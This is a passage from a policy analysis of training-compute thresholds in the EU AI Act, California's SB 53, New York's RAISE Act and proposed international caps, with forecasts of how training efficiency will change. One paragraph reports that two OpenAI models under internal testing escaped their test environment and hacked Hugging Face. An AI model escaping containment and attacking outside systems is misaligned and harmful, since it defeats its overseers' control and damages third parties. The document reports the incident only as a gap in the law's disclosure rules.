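The EU gives its executive the most power over its threshold. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. *Article 51, EU AI Act* requires the Commission to amend the figure when necessary to reflect the state of the art, as algorithms improve and hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a regulation it drafts after consulting experts from the member governments. The change takes effect unless a majority in the European Parliament or the Council, where the governments sit, objects within three months, or six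 if either body asks for more time.

The Commission doesn't have to start by any particular date, though. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. He expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months. The Commission began enforcing the duties on these models on 2 August (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026), with the threshold still at 10²⁵.

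California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change this definition. It has to consider federal and international standards, whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, and whether outsiders can check this. The department only advises, so changing the number takes a new law. State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an official list, gives due dates through 2039 but showed no report filed by August 2026.

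Earlier proposals would have made the threshold much easier to change. *SB 1047*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update its definition by regulation every year. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 gave a similar power to the Attorney General. Lawmakers then replaced that power with the yearly report in response to opposition, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly (2025). California therefore has a review provision, the kind of clause with the weakest record in the research on sanctions.

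New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its threshold is 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review, and Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that amendments signed in March brought key definitions into line with California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may adopt rules to implement the act, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. Such a power normally lets an agency fill in details, but it probably doesn't let the office change a number the legislature wrote into the statute. Illinois has also enacted a law on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

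The US executive order of October 2023 had the simplest procedure for updating its threshold and was in force for the shortest time. It required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the government, and told the Commerce Secretary to define the threshold properly and keep it up to date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. His administration has since built its own system for examining models before release. Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions* that the government has not published this framework and that outsiders do not know which models it covers. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any threshold it contains is out of date.

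### A fixed number can become too high and too low at once

Researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computation. If the efficiency of training doubles every d months, then after t months a given amount of training achieves as much as

g = 2^(t/d)

times that amount achieves today. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts the doubling time at 16 months, which matches an OpenAI estimate from 2020 for image recognition. That is a gain of about 1.7-fold a year and 4.8-fold in three years. Language models have probably improved faster. Ho and colleagues, in a 2024 study, estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which gives 23-fold in three years.

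| Efficiency doubles every | Training needed in late 2029 to match a 10²⁵ model of today | What 10²⁵ operations in late 2029 would be worth today |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 4.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 8 months | 4.4 × 10²³ | 2.3 × 10²⁶ |

Under the slower estimate, a developer in 2029 could match a model that the EU covers today using about a fifth of the training compute, and the presumption would not apply. Under the faster one, a model trained at the EU's threshold in 2029 would be more capable than any trained at California's threshold today. Both estimates extrapolate past trends and treat efficiency as a single number, although some abilities improve faster than others.

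*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, or 64-fold in three years. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, puts today's leading models near 10²⁷ operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If the trend holds, leading models will use about 6 × 10²⁸ operations by late 2029. The EU's threshold, now about a hundredth of the compute used to train leading models, would then be less than a six-thousandth, and many ordinary developers would exceed it.

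Whether a law should raise or lower its threshold depends on its purpose. A law that aims at a fixed level of danger should lower its threshold over time, because reaching that level takes less and less compute. A law that aims at the leading developers should raise it. SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition on models "at the frontier", which implies raising the threshold. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's guide, presents the yearly review as protection against the law spreading to more and more companies. Reason Foundation worries instead that the law will miss equally powerful models that were trained more efficiently. The EU's text supports changes in either direction, since better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, while keeping up with the state of the art could mean raising it.

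Sacks made his estimate while attacking a draft federal bill, which he says Anthropic wrote, that would set the threshold at 10²⁵. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports his prediction that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. If the largest training runs keep growing, he is probably right about the coverage. But 10²⁵ may still be high enough, since a model trained with that much compute in 2029 could be as capable as one trained with much more now.

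### Computation after training

A model's abilities also depend on how much computation it uses when it runs. A developer can let it work through a problem in thousands of steps, or run many copies on the same problem and keep the best answer. Neither adds to the training total. A model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train stays below California's threshold whether its owner runs one copy for a minute or 10,000 copies for a week.

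*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing thresholds and finds that none imposes a duty based on the computation used to run a model. It still supports using training compute as a first screen for models that might be highly capable. The duties after that screen would need another trigger, but one based on the computation used to run a model would be hard to apply, because companies run the same model for millions of customers with very different needs.

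Updating SB 53's compute threshold would not have closed the law's first serious gap. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure rules, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). In August, OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

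### Who would defend an outdated threshold

Domestic compute thresholds lack several of the forces that keep sanctions in place. They have no foreign opponent, so a legislature that raises one does not reward an enemy, give up a bargaining chip or teach other governments to wait out restrictions. The regulated companies also employ voters and can lobby lawmakers directly. This suggests that governments should find thresholds easier to loosen than sanctions, and the short record is mostly consistent with that. The federal order lasted less than 15 months, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after the legislature agreed to revise it. She had objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough detail, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

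Some firms may gain from a threshold that others have to meet. Sacks argues that a threshold of 10²⁵ would favour the best-funded laboratories, which can absorb compliance costs more easily than smaller rivals. This is somewhat plausible for the EU, where the compute presumption applies regardless of a company's size. It is less plausible for California, which reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. OpenAI's request in August could be read as an attempt to burden competitors, but OpenAI made it after an embarrassing failure of its own, and the request would have bound OpenAI too. Developers that train efficiently gain if lawmakers never lower the threshold.

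Officials have at least as much reason to fear loosening a threshold as CoCom officials had to fear removing an item from the control list, because the people harmed by a newly exempt model may live in the officials' own state. If they leave the threshold unchanged, they face only complaints about paperwork.

Neglect is probably the most likely reason a threshold would persist. Few companies have to comply, the duties mostly concern disclosure, and a number in a statute gets little attention between crises. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), an analysis of SB 53's first year, describes a dilemma in which acting too early risks "entrenching ineffective policies" and waiting leaves dangers unaddressed. It presents SB 53 as a way to avoid this dilemma because the law generates evidence for later rules. That depends on the legislature acting on the evidence, and so far it has received no report.

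If nobody updates a compute threshold, it covers more companies each year as training runs grow, while increasingly capable models fall below it. A sanction that nobody lifts, by contrast, keeps banning the same trade.

### Adjusting by formula or by test results

A law could include the adjustment from the start. To track a fixed level of capability, the threshold after t months would be

T(t) = T₀ × 2^(−t/d)

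where T₀ is the starting figure and d is the doubling time of training efficiency. The two estimates of d above give thresholds that differ fivefold after only three years, so lawmakers would be writing a disputed forecast into statute. Another formula would set the line at, say, a tenth of the largest known training run. It would start near California's 10²⁶ today and, on the six-month trend, reach about 6 × 10²⁷ in three years. That would keep the law on the leading developers, but it would exempt new models more capable than those that worry lawmakers now. It would also depend on companies' own figures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that none of the jurisdictions it examined has an independent technical means of checking them.

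Both formulas would keep updating the threshold without a vote, so neglect would no longer be a problem. Bertuzzi describes the EU's decision as a choice between adaptability and legal predictability. A published formula is more predictable than a delegated act that might come at any time, though developers might still object that a moving threshold makes long projects hard to plan.

Tests of what a model can do would track lawmakers' concerns more closely than training compute does. A model that helped an amateur attack a power grid would trigger duties however little training it had needed. But a developer learns the test results only after building the model, and California's criteria favour definitions that a developer can apply beforehand. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that tests miss dangers nobody has thought to test for, and argues that compute is preferable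 because regulators can measure it early and objectively.

The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations poses systemic risk, but the Commission can also designate models on other grounds, even if they were trained with less compute. An outdated threshold therefore does less harm, provided that officials use this power. Postponing work on the other criteria in 2026 weakened that safeguard.

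Lawmakers could instead let a regulator set the threshold. A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would cover developers above 10²⁶ operations or above a figure set by a new commission through regulation. In November 2026 Newsom's office recommended that the state have power to cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to work on the recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). A bill introduced in December would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving laboratories can devote to using AI to build more powerful AI, and the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter (Focal News,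 *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI*, 2026). The bill would delegate more power than the legislature refused to grant in 2025. Regular revisions can also be poorly justified, as when officials raised the computer limits around 2000 on thin evidence.

### Proposed international caps

Some researchers want governments to agree on an outright limit on training compute. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. It labels those four by their first authors, Al Ramiah, Scher, Miotti and Aguirre.

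| Proposal | Ban training above | License or monitor training above | Ban computing clusters faster than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah | 10²⁵ operations | | |
| Scher | 10²⁴ | 10²² | |
| Miotti | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ operations a second |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ operations a second |

The bans' compute thresholds differ by up to a factor of a thousand. Sacks estimates that the highest are about equal to the compute used to train today's leading models. The lowest would prohibit training runs that use more than a thousandth of that, which is roughly three times what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

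The speed limits are meant to slow a forbidden training run. Even at full speed, a cluster at Aguirre's limit would need 10²⁷ / 10²⁰ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the training cap. A cluster at Miotti's limit would need more than three years, which would give inspectors much longer to find the run.

A fixed cap on training compute allows more capable models as training becomes more efficient. Under Scher's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could match one of today's 10²⁵ FLOP models once efficiency had improved tenfold. That would take about 27 months if efficiency doubles every eight months, or 53 months if it doubles every 16. The cap might slow these gains, because researchers find better methods partly by running large experiments. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* acknowledges that any fixed threshold would soon be outdated and proposes letting regulators revise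 it quickly, on the model of the EU's delegated acts. This would be hard to copy in a new treaty, because each country might insist on a veto. EU governments have already given the Commission the power to make such changes and can block one only by majority.

Proposals for caps include much less detail on how governments would raise a cap or leave the agreement. A sanction can end when its target complies, but a training cap has no target. Its termination requirement would have to specify what people must learn first, such as a method of controlling more powerful models that independent experts accept. Without such a condition, countries would have no agreed evidence to cite, whether they thought the cap too strict or thought the danger had grown. Those that thought it too strict could still argue for changing it or leave the agreement.

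Governments are far from having to settle this. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead a group of 22 countries that want an international body to monitor AI safety, with EU support. The plan would not cap compute, and the United States opposes international regulation of AI.
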